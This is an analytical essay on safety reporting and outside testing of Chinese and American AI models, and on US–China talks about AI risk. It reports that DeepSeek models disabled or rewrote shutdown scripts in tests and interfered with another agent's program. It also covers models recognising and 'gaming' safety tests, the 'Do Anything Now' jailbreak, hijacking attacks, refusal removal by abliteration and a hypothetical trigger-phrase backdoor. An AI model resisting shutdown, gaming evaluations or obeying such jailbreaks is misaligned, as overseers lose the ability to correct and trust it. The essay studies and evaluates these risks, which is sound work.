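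That zero is probably too harsh. The software draws on databases and leaderboards, so it may miss a setting that a developer mentioned late in a long PDF. Most of the benchmarks also measure general ability, not danger. But a reader needs the settings to repeat a test, and a rule that requires only two numbers is not hard to meet.

Readers can rarely compare a score with one from a second organisation, because 98.2% of the combinations of model and measure had a result from only one. In 51.9% of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure for the same model, the results differed by more than 5%. The set-ups often varied, so these differences don't show who was wrong, but they are a reason not to treat one organisation's score as conclusive.

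### Do publishers get credit they haven't earned?

Companies write their own safety reports and have a strong incentive to be selective about what they include. McCaslin and colleagues mention several ways they could do this. A developer can report results only for the version of a model with safeguards. When reporting general capabilities, companies have tested several variants of a model on a benchmark or compared their models with competitors' outdated scores, and they could do the same with safety tests.

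Companies in other industries have behaved worse while publishing a great deal, and the public was harmed by believing the evidence they provided. Tobacco companies paid for favourable research for decades. Volkswagen manipulated its emissions tests. Merck obscured worrying data on its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market.

On this view, a long system card works as advertising. Journalists and officials see 300 pages and assume that the company is careful. They also assume that a competitor that published nothing is reckless, even though its model may be just as safe. An index that awards points for having a report would reinforce this mistake.

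A company deserves very little credit just for publishing a safety report, and none for the report's length. But even a selective report is better than no report, because other people can try to disprove any specific claims it makes.

OpenAI's report on o3 named a test and its format, which let outsiders work out why a reassuring comparison was unreliable. On the Virology Capabilities Test, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, which suggested that the new model had made no progress in an area where progress is dangerous. OpenAI stated that it had used a multiple-choice version with a single correct answer. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran both models on the version it recommends, in which the model must find every correct answer. On that version o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The single-answer version was probably too easy to show the difference. This is not evidence of bad faith,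 because OpenAI's numbers may have been accurate and SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report.

Anthropic has also corrected its own claims. It published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, and three days later clarified that its testers had attacked only one key component of the system that monitors the model. The change matters because an attacker could look for a weakness in the untested components. In the model's system card, Anthropic removed a quotation that came from a different Claude model and corrected its account of findings by the outside group Eleos AI Research.

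The monitoring claim was wrong for three days, but when it was corrected, anyone who had relied on it could see exactly what had changed. If the company had said only "we tested our monitoring thoroughly", the statement would have been too vague to need a correction.

This defence works only if someone can check the claims. Outsiders could not independently test Mythos 5 because Anthropic had not released it to the public. Simula found that outsiders also could not reproduce some of the results for the model's public counterpart. For claims like these, readers still depend largely on the company's honesty or on the few testers to whom it gives access.

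### Comparing a country with many reports to one with few

Suppose developers in one country publish reports on 40 of their 50 models, but only four of those reports include the human comparison and test conditions that readers need to interpret the results. Developers in another country publish six reports, and all six include both. The second country has more reports that readers can interpret, but a count of all reports would not show this.

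The United States probably still leads in dangerous-capability testing after this correction, because even a thin report gives outsiders something to check, unlike a missing one. But the lead is smaller than readers might infer from page counts. Reed and colleagues compared reports from companies with unusually good documentation, and one report still met barely a quarter of the criteria on its best-documented test. The comparison included no Chinese company, so there are no equivalent grades for Chinese reports.

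Reports also make a company's faults easier to find. Simula could list regressions in Mythos 5, and SecureBio could correct the account of o3, because American companies had published the earlier figures. Nobody can compile a list of regressions for a developer that publishes no results for successive models. A reader who judges countries by their known failures would therefore penalise those whose companies disclose more.

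A fairer comparison would take one flagship model from each developer and ask the same questions about each risk: what danger the test is meant to measure, which version of the model the developer tested, whether the safeguards were off, how people scored on the same test, and what result would have stopped the release. A short report can then rate higher than a long one. DeepSeek's unflattering jailbreak figures for R1, for example, would deserve more credit than fifty pages of reassuring scores with nothing to compare them to.

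## What outside testers can establish without the developer's report

An outside assessment is a test of a named model by anyone other than its developer, such as a government institute, a university, a company or a hobbyist. Z.ai published no results on cyberattacks, agent security or safeguards when it released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. A month later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reported results on all three. The US government's testers had obtained them by downloading the model and running the tests themselves. Outsiders can therefore learn about a model's safety without the developer's report, but what they can find out depends on their access to the model.

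### Weights, interfaces and cooperation

| Access | What testers can examine | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded weights | The exact model that anyone can run, with no filters around it | Training history, unreleased versions, the model before safety training, the filters on the developer's own service |
| Public interface | The product as customers get it, filters included | All of the above except the filters' effects, and usually the weights |
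| Cooperation from the developer | Whatever the developer agrees to share, such as unreleased versions, training records or a model with its filters off | Whatever it declines to share |

Outsiders have the most freedom to test a model when they can download its weights. Their copy never changes, so another laboratory can repeat a test on exactly the same model. The developer also never sees the questions. Testers can remove the model's refusals, either with further training or by abliteration, which edits the weights directly. The modified model resembles the helpful-only versions that Anthropic tests, but outsiders can't go back to the model as it was before safety training.

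The weights also contain no record of how the developer made them. In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, accused Moonshot of improperly extracting data from American models and illegally acquiring advanced Nvidia chips, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. A tester with the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3 might notice that its answers resemble an American model's, but couldn't determine whether either accusation was true.

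Some behaviour may never show up in a test. The House Homeland Security Committee warned in a November 2026 report that the behaviour and security of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. In an extreme case, a Chinese or American developer could train a model to write insecure code only when a certain phrase appears, and testers who didn't know the phrase would probably never see it happen.

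Testers using a public interface often can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter. The hosted versions of DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and ByteDance's Doubao block some sensitive queries before the model answers, and a download doesn't include that filter. But some political slant is in the weights. When CAISI ran DeepSeek V3.1 on local computers in 2025, the model followed misleading Chinese Communist Party talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese answers, compared with 2–3% for American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*.

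Cooperation can fill the remaining gaps. SecureBio found the variant of GPT-6.2 Astra that rarely refused only because OpenAI had handed over unreleased versions.

### GLM-5.2 on American servers

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on rented cloud servers. To check that it had set up the model correctly, it first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores. It did not use Z.ai's hosted service, and it cautions that results there might differ, especially on safeguards.

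Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI disagreed. On a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. The gap was smaller on a well-known public test of software repairs, where contamination is more likely, with GLM-5.2 at 75.3% and Opus 4.8 at 87.1%.

The safeguards results depended on how the testers phrased the request. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused when ten tasks asked it, with no stated malicious purpose, to turn a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working attack. It answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI graded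 these answers for compliance and detail, not accuracy, so a confident wrong answer counted against the model as much as a correct one.

CAISI tried 31 public hijacking attacks on Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and none got the model to follow an attacker's instructions. The model also withstood custom-made attacks better than the other open-weight models, though not as well as the closed American ones.

CAISI combines scores from many tests into a single number with item response theory, a method first developed for human examinations. Each model has a capability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and the probability *p* that the model solves the task follows from

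*p* / (1 − *p*) = e^(*θ* − *δ*)

The left-hand side is the odds of success. CAISI rescales the result so that each additional 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. If a model solves half of a set of equally hard tasks, its odds are 1 to 1. A model 400 points higher would have odds of 10 to 1 and solve 91% of them, and a model 200 points higher would solve 76%.

CAISI then looks for an American model with a similar number. Overall, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In cyber capability, it matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The formula treats capability as a single quantity, so it can hide that a model is strong at one kind of task and weak at another.

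The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reached a roughly similar conclusion with its own tests of GLM-5.2, for which Z.ai had published no cyber results. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on 70 short cyber tasks and the older Opus 4.5 on a longer simulated attack, which puts it four to seven months behind the leading closed models. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks and did worse on the simulated attack. In 2025, UK AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models.

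### Kimi K3 before its weights came out

Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to users on July 16, 2026, and announced that it would release the weights by July 27. The two institutes tested the hosted version together and published their results on July 23 as UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 was more capable than GLM-5.2 but well behind the best American models:

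| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps completed in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, on average | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Browser flaws, out of 41, turned into full control of the target | – | 0 | 20 on average |

K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to attack the simulated network, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The network had no defenders and contained a planted route through it, but the institutes conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone gives it a way in.

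Small differences between models deserve less attention, because the same model's score can vary between reports. K3 scored 32% on the browser test overall and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, but CAISI's own report, published six days earlier, put GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on the same test. The institutes don't explain why GLM-5.2's two scores differ, though the cause may be how they ran the test.

The assessment appeared while Moonshot could still withhold the weights. Outside tests of open-weight models rarely come that early, and this one was possible only because Moonshot staged the release. But the hosting arrangement limited which tests the institutes could run, so they tested only cyber capabilities and based their overall estimate on a single benchmark. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot later released the weights.

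### Do open weights make a safety report unnecessary?

A developer could argue that anyone can download an open-weight model and test its safety, and that independent results are worth more than the developer's own. The case of GLM-5.2 partly supports this argument. Outside testers filled every gap that CAISI listed in Z.ai's reporting, and readers have less reason to suspect CAISI of favoring Z.ai than to suspect Z.ai of favoring itself.

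But most models never get this kind of testing. Between September 2025 and July 2026, CAISI published five assessments of Chinese models, one of them with UK AISI, covering seven models in total. SemiAnalysis counted 857 Chinese releases since 2021. Government testers choose flagship models, so someone who installs a small model on a company laptop will seldom find an official test of it.

Outside testers' results also tend to come too late to affect the release. CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, according to a writer in Just Security who led AI diplomacy at the State Department at the time. The Commerce Department then held the results for months because its leadership could not decide what to do with them. CAISI published its evaluation of R1 and two other DeepSeek models at the end of September. R1 gave detailed harmful answers to most jailbreak prompts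 and tried to send an attacker two-factor login codes in 37% of hijacking tests, compared with 4% for American models. DeepSeek published its own safety results the same month, so users had neither set of results for the first eight months after R1's release.

Soon after DeepSeek released R1, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania reported that all of their jailbreak prompts had worked on it, compared with 26% for OpenAI's o1 and 36% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They had spent less than $50, according to Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals*. A cheap, fast test like this can show that a model often fails to refuse harmful requests, but it doesn't measure dangerous capabilities.

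Open weights make a missing report less harmful, because outsiders can eventually recover much of the information about the model's behaviour. They don't replace a report, because only the developer can explain why it released the model, what it tested beforehand and what result would have changed that decision. The developer is also the only one who can publish test results before the first download.

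### Two tests of shutdown

In November 2026 the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI published *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, which DeepSeek had commissioned. It assesses the August version of V4 Pro for five kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Concordia AI says it designed, ran and interpreted the tests, agreed its fee in advance, and gave DeepSeek no chance to revise or veto the findings.

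*DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, in tests without added guardrails, V4 Pro rewrote its shutdown script in 40% of the relevant cases. Concordia stressed that this happened in scripted tests, not in live use. It found only a limited ability to self-replicate or to deceive the model's creators, and substantial improvements since the April version. But *Modelo de inteligência artificial da DeepSeek resistiu a tentativas de desativação* (dnoticias.pt, 2026) adds that those improvements depend on safeguards that a technically skilled user can bypass.

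Fangcun AI, another Beijing group, tested a different model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017, through the public interface, without help, money or free computing time from DeepSeek. When warned that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. When Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2%, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. In a separate long task, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere.

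The fall from 39% to 2% makes the headline figure less alarming for a business that writes its instructions carefully. The fall is less comforting for an open-weight model, because whoever runs a copy chooses the instructions. Fangcun's researchers attribute the behaviour mainly to the model's drive to finish its task, which would also explain why a plain instruction works so well.

The similarity between 40% and 39% is probably a coincidence, since the models and the test set-ups differed. But a group without DeepSeek's cooperation could still study the same kind of behaviour. Concordia's tests were black-box, meaning that its staff saw only the model's inputs and outputs, so DeepSeek's commission seems to have provided money and a public promise of independence more than special access. Fangcun dates its tests from October 4 to October 25, but DeepSeek released the model on October 17,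 so Fangcun may have spent the first two weeks on older versions, which it used for comparison.

Commissioned tests are becoming more common in China. Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación* reports that Tencent hired Fangcun and the Israeli-American start-up Alice to examine its Hy4 model, and that Concordia worked with Z.ai in September.

### Models that recognise tests

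Fangcun also warned that V4.1 Flash often appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This usually shows up in a model's written reasoning, for example as a remark that the company in the scenario is probably fictional.

In June 2026 Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, measured it with a version of an Anthropic test that threatens a model's goals or its continued operation in an invented scenario. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* gives these rates:

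| Model | Evaluation awareness |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nearly 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 60% |
| GLM-5.1 | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17% |

Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that the rate for Chinese models had been close to zero only a few months before. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in November that leading models from both China and the West could recognise safety tests. The highest rate in Neo's table belongs to an American model, so this isn't unique to Chinese models.

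A model can recognise a test without behaving differently because of it. It may write "this looks like a test" and then act exactly as it would have anyway. The Next Web's article treats recognition and changed behaviour as the same thing, but a rate of 60% doesn't show that Kimi K2.6 changed its behaviour in 60% of cases. To find that out, testers would have to compare its behaviour in scenarios it recognises as tests with its behaviour in similar ones it doesn't.

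A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual, which would make the shutdown figures too low, or it may treat the scenario as a story and play the villain, which would make them too high. Developers face this problem too, but they can compare their test results with records of real use. Outsiders generally don't have such records, and developers don't have them for downloaded copies either.

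Neo's jailbreak tests are easier to interpret. "Do Anything Now", a three-year-old prompt that tells a model to ignore its safety training, worked on V4 Pro but not on Kimi K2.6 or Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max.

### Testing inside China

Chinese institutions also test Chinese models, and the state-affiliated institute CAICT does so most regularly. In July 2025 it sorted 15 models by risk level in tests of code-writing models' safety. *Abandoned?*, ChinAI's mid-2025 review of three Chinese safety benchmarks, reports that CAICT launched its benchmark in April 2024 and had released new results every quarter since. The other two had lapsed, with one not updated since December 2023 and no models added to the other since January 2024.

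CAICT's anonymised results can also be vague. It reported that harmful output from an unnamed Chinese reasoning model had risen by 200% under attack, which could mean a rise from 1% to 3% or from 30% to 90%. The results are more helpful in the exceptional cases where CAICT names the model. In a joint test with the financial technology company Ant Group, it found sensitive content in 6% of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning processes, so a model can produce a harmless answer after writing out content that its developer doesn't want users to see.

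CAICT scheduled its 2026 round for June and July. ChinAI lists five categories, with tests on subjects including smartphones, development platforms and agents. Companies choose whether to register, so one that expects a bad grade can stay away. Good published grades therefore would not show that the average Chinese model is safe.

The work of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, comes closer to what Western readers mean by frontier risk. In September 2025 Digitimes reported that the laboratory had warned that AI systems might copy themselves to other machines without human oversight, and had singled out versions of DeepSeek's V3 and R1. The laboratory published an updated risk assessment, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), in February 2026. Its framework has yellow lines, which call for stronger safeguards, and red lines, at which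 development should stop.

Apart from its commissioned work, Concordia runs a monitoring platform that compares models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The platform covers cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. Concordia launched a second version in July 2026. Chinese organisations have therefore published findings on risks that most Chinese developers leave out of their own documents.

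### Money, effort and comparisons

Computing time is a fairly small expense for outside testers. UK AISI estimates that one long run of its simulated attack costs $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. Building the test costs more, because specialists have to set up the network and write questions that can't be found online.

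Poor elicitation is harder to rule out. UK AISI concedes that it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, since it made no special effort to get the best out of each one. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai had published. Outside testers would not have known to use that prompt if Z.ai had not published it, so a developer's documentation can improve outside tests. CAISI also did not remove the models' trained refusals or test versions from which others had removed them. It describes its safeguards results for open-weight models as a lower bound on misuse.

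An outside tester's conclusion can depend on which models it compares. In 2025 CAISI reported that GPT-5-mini matched or beat DeepSeek V3.1 on complete tasks while costing about 35% less. In 2026 UK AISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task, against $12.50 for Opus 4.5. Both findings can be right, because CAISI chose a small, cheap American model for its comparison and UK AISI chose an expensive one.

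In its safeguards tests, CAISI ran the American models with their developers' filters on and the Chinese models without any filters. CAISI explains its reasons, and the setup matches what people get when they subscribe to Claude or install GLM-5.2 at home. But it means the tests partly compare hosted models with open-weight ones, rather than American safety training with Chinese. A fairer test of national differences would include American open-weight models, as CAISI's 2025 evaluation did with OpenAI's gpt-oss.

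Developers also choose flattering comparisons. In its assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI presented the benchmarks DeepSeek had selected alongside others that DeepSeek's report left out, so readers could compare the two sets.

### Seventy-two hours

In *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Remler (2026) proposes that the Commerce Department publish a national security risk assessment of advanced Chinese systems within 72 hours of their release. In June 2026 he complained that the department had published only three, all weeks or months late. This was a little unfair to the most recent one, an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 that CAISI (2026) published on May 1, a week after the model's release on April 24 (Trivium China, *DeepSeek’s latest model underwhelms*, 2026).

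No official assessment with a known delay has met his deadline, and neither did Concordia's.

| Model | Available from | Tester | Results published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | CAISI | September 30, 2025 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 24, 2026 | CAISI | May 1, 2026 | 7 days |
| GLM-5.2 | June 16, 2026 | CAISI | July 17, 2026 | 31 days |
| Kimi K3 (hosted) | July 16, 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI | July 23, 2026 | 7 days |
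| DeepSeek V4 Pro, August version | August 13, 2026 | Concordia AI | November 26, 2026 | 105 days |

Three days would probably be enough for automated tests of jailbreaks and hijacking if the testers had everything ready, but would leave very little time for tests that need expert graders. The Kimi K3 assessment took a week and covered only cyber capabilities. A department with a fixed deadline might publish limited results or run only the easiest tests, though it could avoid this by publishing a preliminary assessment first and a full one later.

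Even if the assessment were published on time, it would appear after the model's weights had been released. It could help a hospital or a bank decide whether to install the model, but it couldn't keep criminals from getting it. Testing before release would be more useful, but the government needs the developer's cooperation to do it.

On August 4, 2026, White House officials told American AI companies in a closed meeting that the Trump administration's new safety framework would exempt open-weight models from government testing, according to unnamed people cited in a Bloomberg report that The Straits Times carried. The framework follows from a June 2026 executive order, which outlined a voluntary programme for companies to submit their most advanced models for review. The government had not published the framework at the time of the report and might never do so.

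The exemption doesn't stop CAISI from downloading a Chinese model and testing it, as it did with GLM-5.2. It may change little for Chinese developers, who were unlikely to volunteer unreleased models to the US government. It matters more for American companies that release open weights, because the government could realistically have seen their models before release. It is also strange that officials may examine hosted models before release, which developers could still restrict later, but not open-weight models, which nobody can recall once they are released.

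### Who believes a rival government

Some readers will discount anything that Washington publishes about Chinese AI. When CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". His department oversees CAISI and also has an interest in selling American technology. The business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) published a Chinese translation of Remler's report in *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026), with an introduction that dismisses the alleged security threats as material for lobbying the US government to suppress China.

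Several findings are hard to explain as propaganda, though the suspicion is reasonable. CAISI reported that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than other open-weight models and was probably the most capable of them. UK AISI reported that open-weight models were catching up, which does not help American developers sell their models, although Britain is a close US ally and the two institutes work together. Concordia and Fangcun, both based in Beijing, found that DeepSeek models sometimes disabled their own shutdown mechanisms, so that evidence does not depend on trusting an American source.

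Open weights also let a sceptic repeat a public test. The browser benchmark that CAISI used is public, so a Chinese laboratory could run GLM-5.2 on it and publish its own score. The biology questions and the hijacking test are private, for good reasons, so outsiders have to trust CAISI's results on them, which are among the most important for safety. It would help to give the questions to a testing body that both the American and Chinese governments trust, but none exists yet.

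Evaluation results may not change people's minds, even when people accept them. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian points out that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones, yet people in Washington keep describing China as catching up or even winning.

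## How missing safety reports affect argument and talks between governments

Americans have little published evidence of how carefully most Chinese developers test their models. In public argument, this could make it easier to accuse China of recklessness and to oppose slowing AI development. In official talks, it could leave diplomats with less to discuss and less reason to believe each other. The effect on public argument is visible in some headlines but hard to find in anyone's policy. The effect on talks is even harder to find, because the two governments set up a standing dialogue on AI in 2026, when published Chinese test results were still rare.

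### From a missing report to a case against slowing down

The usual argument is that a government can't see into a rival's laboratories, so it judges the rival partly by its public documents. If these are missing, the government is more likely to suspect the rival of carelessness. It will then be less willing to slow down its own companies, because the rival might overtake them.

*Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* expresses nearly as much worry about a catastrophe from Chinese AI as about one from American AI. It says this worry would be "somewhat less" if Chinese companies tested for dangerous capabilities before release and followed published safety policies. But the worry is based mainly on a forecast that the American lead, which the paper puts at a year at most, will shrink, so even a complete set of Chinese safety reports would remove only part of it.

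Not knowing what Chinese models can do may matter more in Washington than not knowing how their developers test them. After Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) described China's progress towards frontier models as one of the biggest unknowns in AI security. Z.ai could have partly reduced that uncertainty by publishing cyberattack test results at launch. CAISI supplied such results a month later. The same article attributes slow preparations to infighting in Washington and industry disagreement about how to measure AI risk, both of which were outside Z.ai's control.

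A missing safety report is weak evidence of carelessness in a country where almost no developers publish them. An American who is used to long system cards may still see a Chinese developer's missing report as a serious warning sign.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that suspicion leads to racing. Whether a country can slow down without falling behind depends on whether its rival would slow down too, and safety reports don't show that. A company could test every model thoroughly, publish all the results and still train the next model as fast as it can. Suspicion can also discourage racing, since a government that thinks its rival is careless has more reason to want an agreement with it.

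### The pacing dispute of autumn 2026

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slowdown. The host of the Trivium China Podcast summarised it as a call for American AI companies to slow their own development so that safeguards could keep up, and for regulators to step in. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, quote one of the essay's premises, Amodei's belief that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world.

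That premise concerns who is ahead, and Chinese companies couldn't change it by publishing more. A flawless system card from Moonshot, for example, wouldn't change the size of the American lead. In a policy paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped Chinese companies from evading chip controls and from distilling American models, which means training a model on another model's answers. Anthropic adds that such a lead would also help efforts to engage Chinese experts on AI safety.

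The Trump administration rejected Amodei's proposal. The podcast's guest, Kendra Schaefer, who heads technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium, said the administration's reason was that the United States couldn't risk slowing down because China was not slowing down. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's position was slightly different. According to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*, he told CNBC on September 21 that companies are responsible for what their agents do and "can slow down anytime they want to".

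The replies from China mostly attacked Amodei's motives. The state outlets China Daily and Global Times both questioned why he had made his proposal, with an opinion piece in China Daily calling it a "self-serving bid for profit". A diplomatic statement rejected a coordinated slowdown. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay that discussed some of the existential risks but also hinted that American companies were hypocrites. Schaefer, who described these replies on the podcast, thinks that China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem.

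In these accounts, people argued about who leads, who profits and who would gain from a pause. Nobody said their reason was that Chinese companies publish too few safety results.

SemiAnalysis published its count on October 8, almost four weeks after Amodei's essay, so its 3.6% figure can't have caused any of the positions that governments took in September. The title, *Beijing Will Not Pace the Frontier*, is plainly a reply to Amodei. But a count of what nine companies have published since 2021 is poor evidence for the title's claim, because it doesn't show what the Chinese government would accept in a negotiation. China's rejection of a coordinated slowdown is much better evidence.

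News outlets reported the same Reuters story quite differently. The Russian business agency Prime headlined its version "Reuters: Chinese companies are hiding the truth about the safety of their AI models". Prime's article, *Reuters* (2026), gives the right figures but leaves out the caveats that companies may have tested privately and that SemiAnalysis had no comparable count for American developers. It does mention that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish safety reports. The Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao kept both caveats. Arab48 said in its first sentence that the count showed a gap in disclosure and did not prove that internal tests were missing.

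Prime's headline is a well-documented case of missing reports turning into an accusation. "Hiding" implies that the companies have results and that the results are bad, and SemiAnalysis had found neither. A link to government policy is only asserted so far. In Reuters's reports of his November 10 speech and November 20 interview, Bessent doesn't mention the count. In the interview, he called Chinese models "dangerous" and gave their use in cyberattacks as the reason.

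### Publishing does not always reduce suspicion

Publishing safety results does not always reassure rivals, even if missing reports make them suspicious. DeepSeek published a poor jailbreak result for R1, which gave critics an argument against joining a Chinese initiative. The journal *Nature* had carried an opinion piece urging other countries to join the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed and which would be based in Shanghai. Lingua Sinica replied that a country whose leading model was so easy to jailbreak was a doubtful leader on AI safety.

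Anthropic publishes some of the longest safety reports in the industry, but they don't seem to have reassured the Chinese authorities. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that the authorities have told people in China to uninstall and avoid the company's models, citing security flaws that would let the United States monitor users. A system card was unlikely to ease that fear, because it describes how a model behaves in tests, and the authorities were worried about who might be collecting the data.

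Both cases involve people who already distrusted the other side. Publishing may have more effect on readers who have not made up their minds, such as a foreign bank that is choosing between two models and has no stake in who leads the AI race. But the readers who matter most for a slowdown are officials and their advisers in Washington and Beijing, who are among the least neutral.

### The case as China makes it

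The Chinese case has several parts, which different people make and which don't all stand or fall together.

One argument for not publishing is that the state already supervises AI where it reaches the public. China's binding rules mainly cover applications and their effects on users, and developers must pass a review before they offer a chatbot to people in China. On this view, a company is accountable to its regulator. If the regulator has seen the test results and approved the service, the company has done its duty, and the lack of a public report isn't evidence of wrongdoing. This position is coherent, and people in many countries accept the same arrangement for food factories and lifts. Its weakness is that Beijing designed the review to control content. MacCarthy thinks officials could easily adapt it to safety risks, but until they do, a developer can pass without showing whether its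 model could help someone develop a pathogen.

Another part of the argument is that a company that releases its model's weights hides less than one that publishes 300 pages about a model outsiders can't download. According to Schaefer's podcast, open weights are now a geopolitical position for China, and roughly 70% of derivative models on Hugging Face build on Chinese base models. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 support much of the argument about open weights, since the Americans didn't need anyone's permission to run them.

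The argument holds only while the weights stay open. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* cites a Reuters report of July 7, 2026, that Chinese regulators were considering limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced models. MacCarthy writes that China is moving towards requiring its most capable models to be closed. If that happens, foreign testers will lose their best source of evidence just as the models become most dangerous, and published reports will matter far more.

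The third part is that American warnings serve American companies. China Daily made this charge against Amodei, and the dispute over distillation reinforces it. On September 8, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to extract the output of American models, and said the Chinese government was probably aware. China called the accusation "groundless". According to the podcast, Chinese commentators now argue that a ban on distillation would be an unfair trading practice and further proof that the United States wants technological hegemony. In Asia Society's conversations in Shanghai, the main grievance was export controls and trade blacklists, and several people argued that American limits on computing power can undermine safety.

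Anthropic would benefit if its competitors slowed down or if the US government cut off their chips, but that doesn't make its warnings false. If self-interest were enough to discredit a claim, it would also discredit governments that dismiss these warnings, because a government whose companies are behind has an obvious interest in calling every proposed pause a trick.

China and the United States also prefer different forums for governing AI. When asked on September 28 whether a dialogue with Washington would be enough to govern AI worldwide, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China wanted the United Nations to remain the main channel but was willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology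 director, wrote after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. A common format for safety reports would therefore have trouble starting at the United Nations, and the two governments would probably have to work it out between themselves.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

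American and Chinese officials have met several times to discuss AI risks.

| Date | Meeting | Outcome on AI |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Officials in Geneva | First government talks on AI, without a joint statement |
| May 2026 | Presidents Trump and Xi in Beijing | Support for new talks, with few details |
| September 20, 2026 | Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York | A dialogue on AI within the trade talks; a US proposal for incident alerts |
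| Late September 2026 | Trump and Xi in Washington | An AI dialogue and a communication channel for incidents |
| November 19, 2026 | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | Verbal agreement on human involvement in military decisions; general support for minimal safeguards |

At the Geneva talks, held under President Biden, the Americans raised China's misuse of AI and the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions. No second round followed before Biden left office, but he and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

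In September 2026, China's commerce ministry described the New York meeting as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The AI talks began as part of a trade negotiation led by US Treasury Secretary Bessent and China's top economic official. Bessent said afterwards that he wanted both sides to agree on the leading dangers, and gave uncontrollable agents and hackers outside government as examples.

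The summit a few days later produced nearly identical statements from both governments, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese wrote "AI". Neither government promised anything about safety reports. Stan notes that the American fact sheet doesn't explain what would count as an incident.

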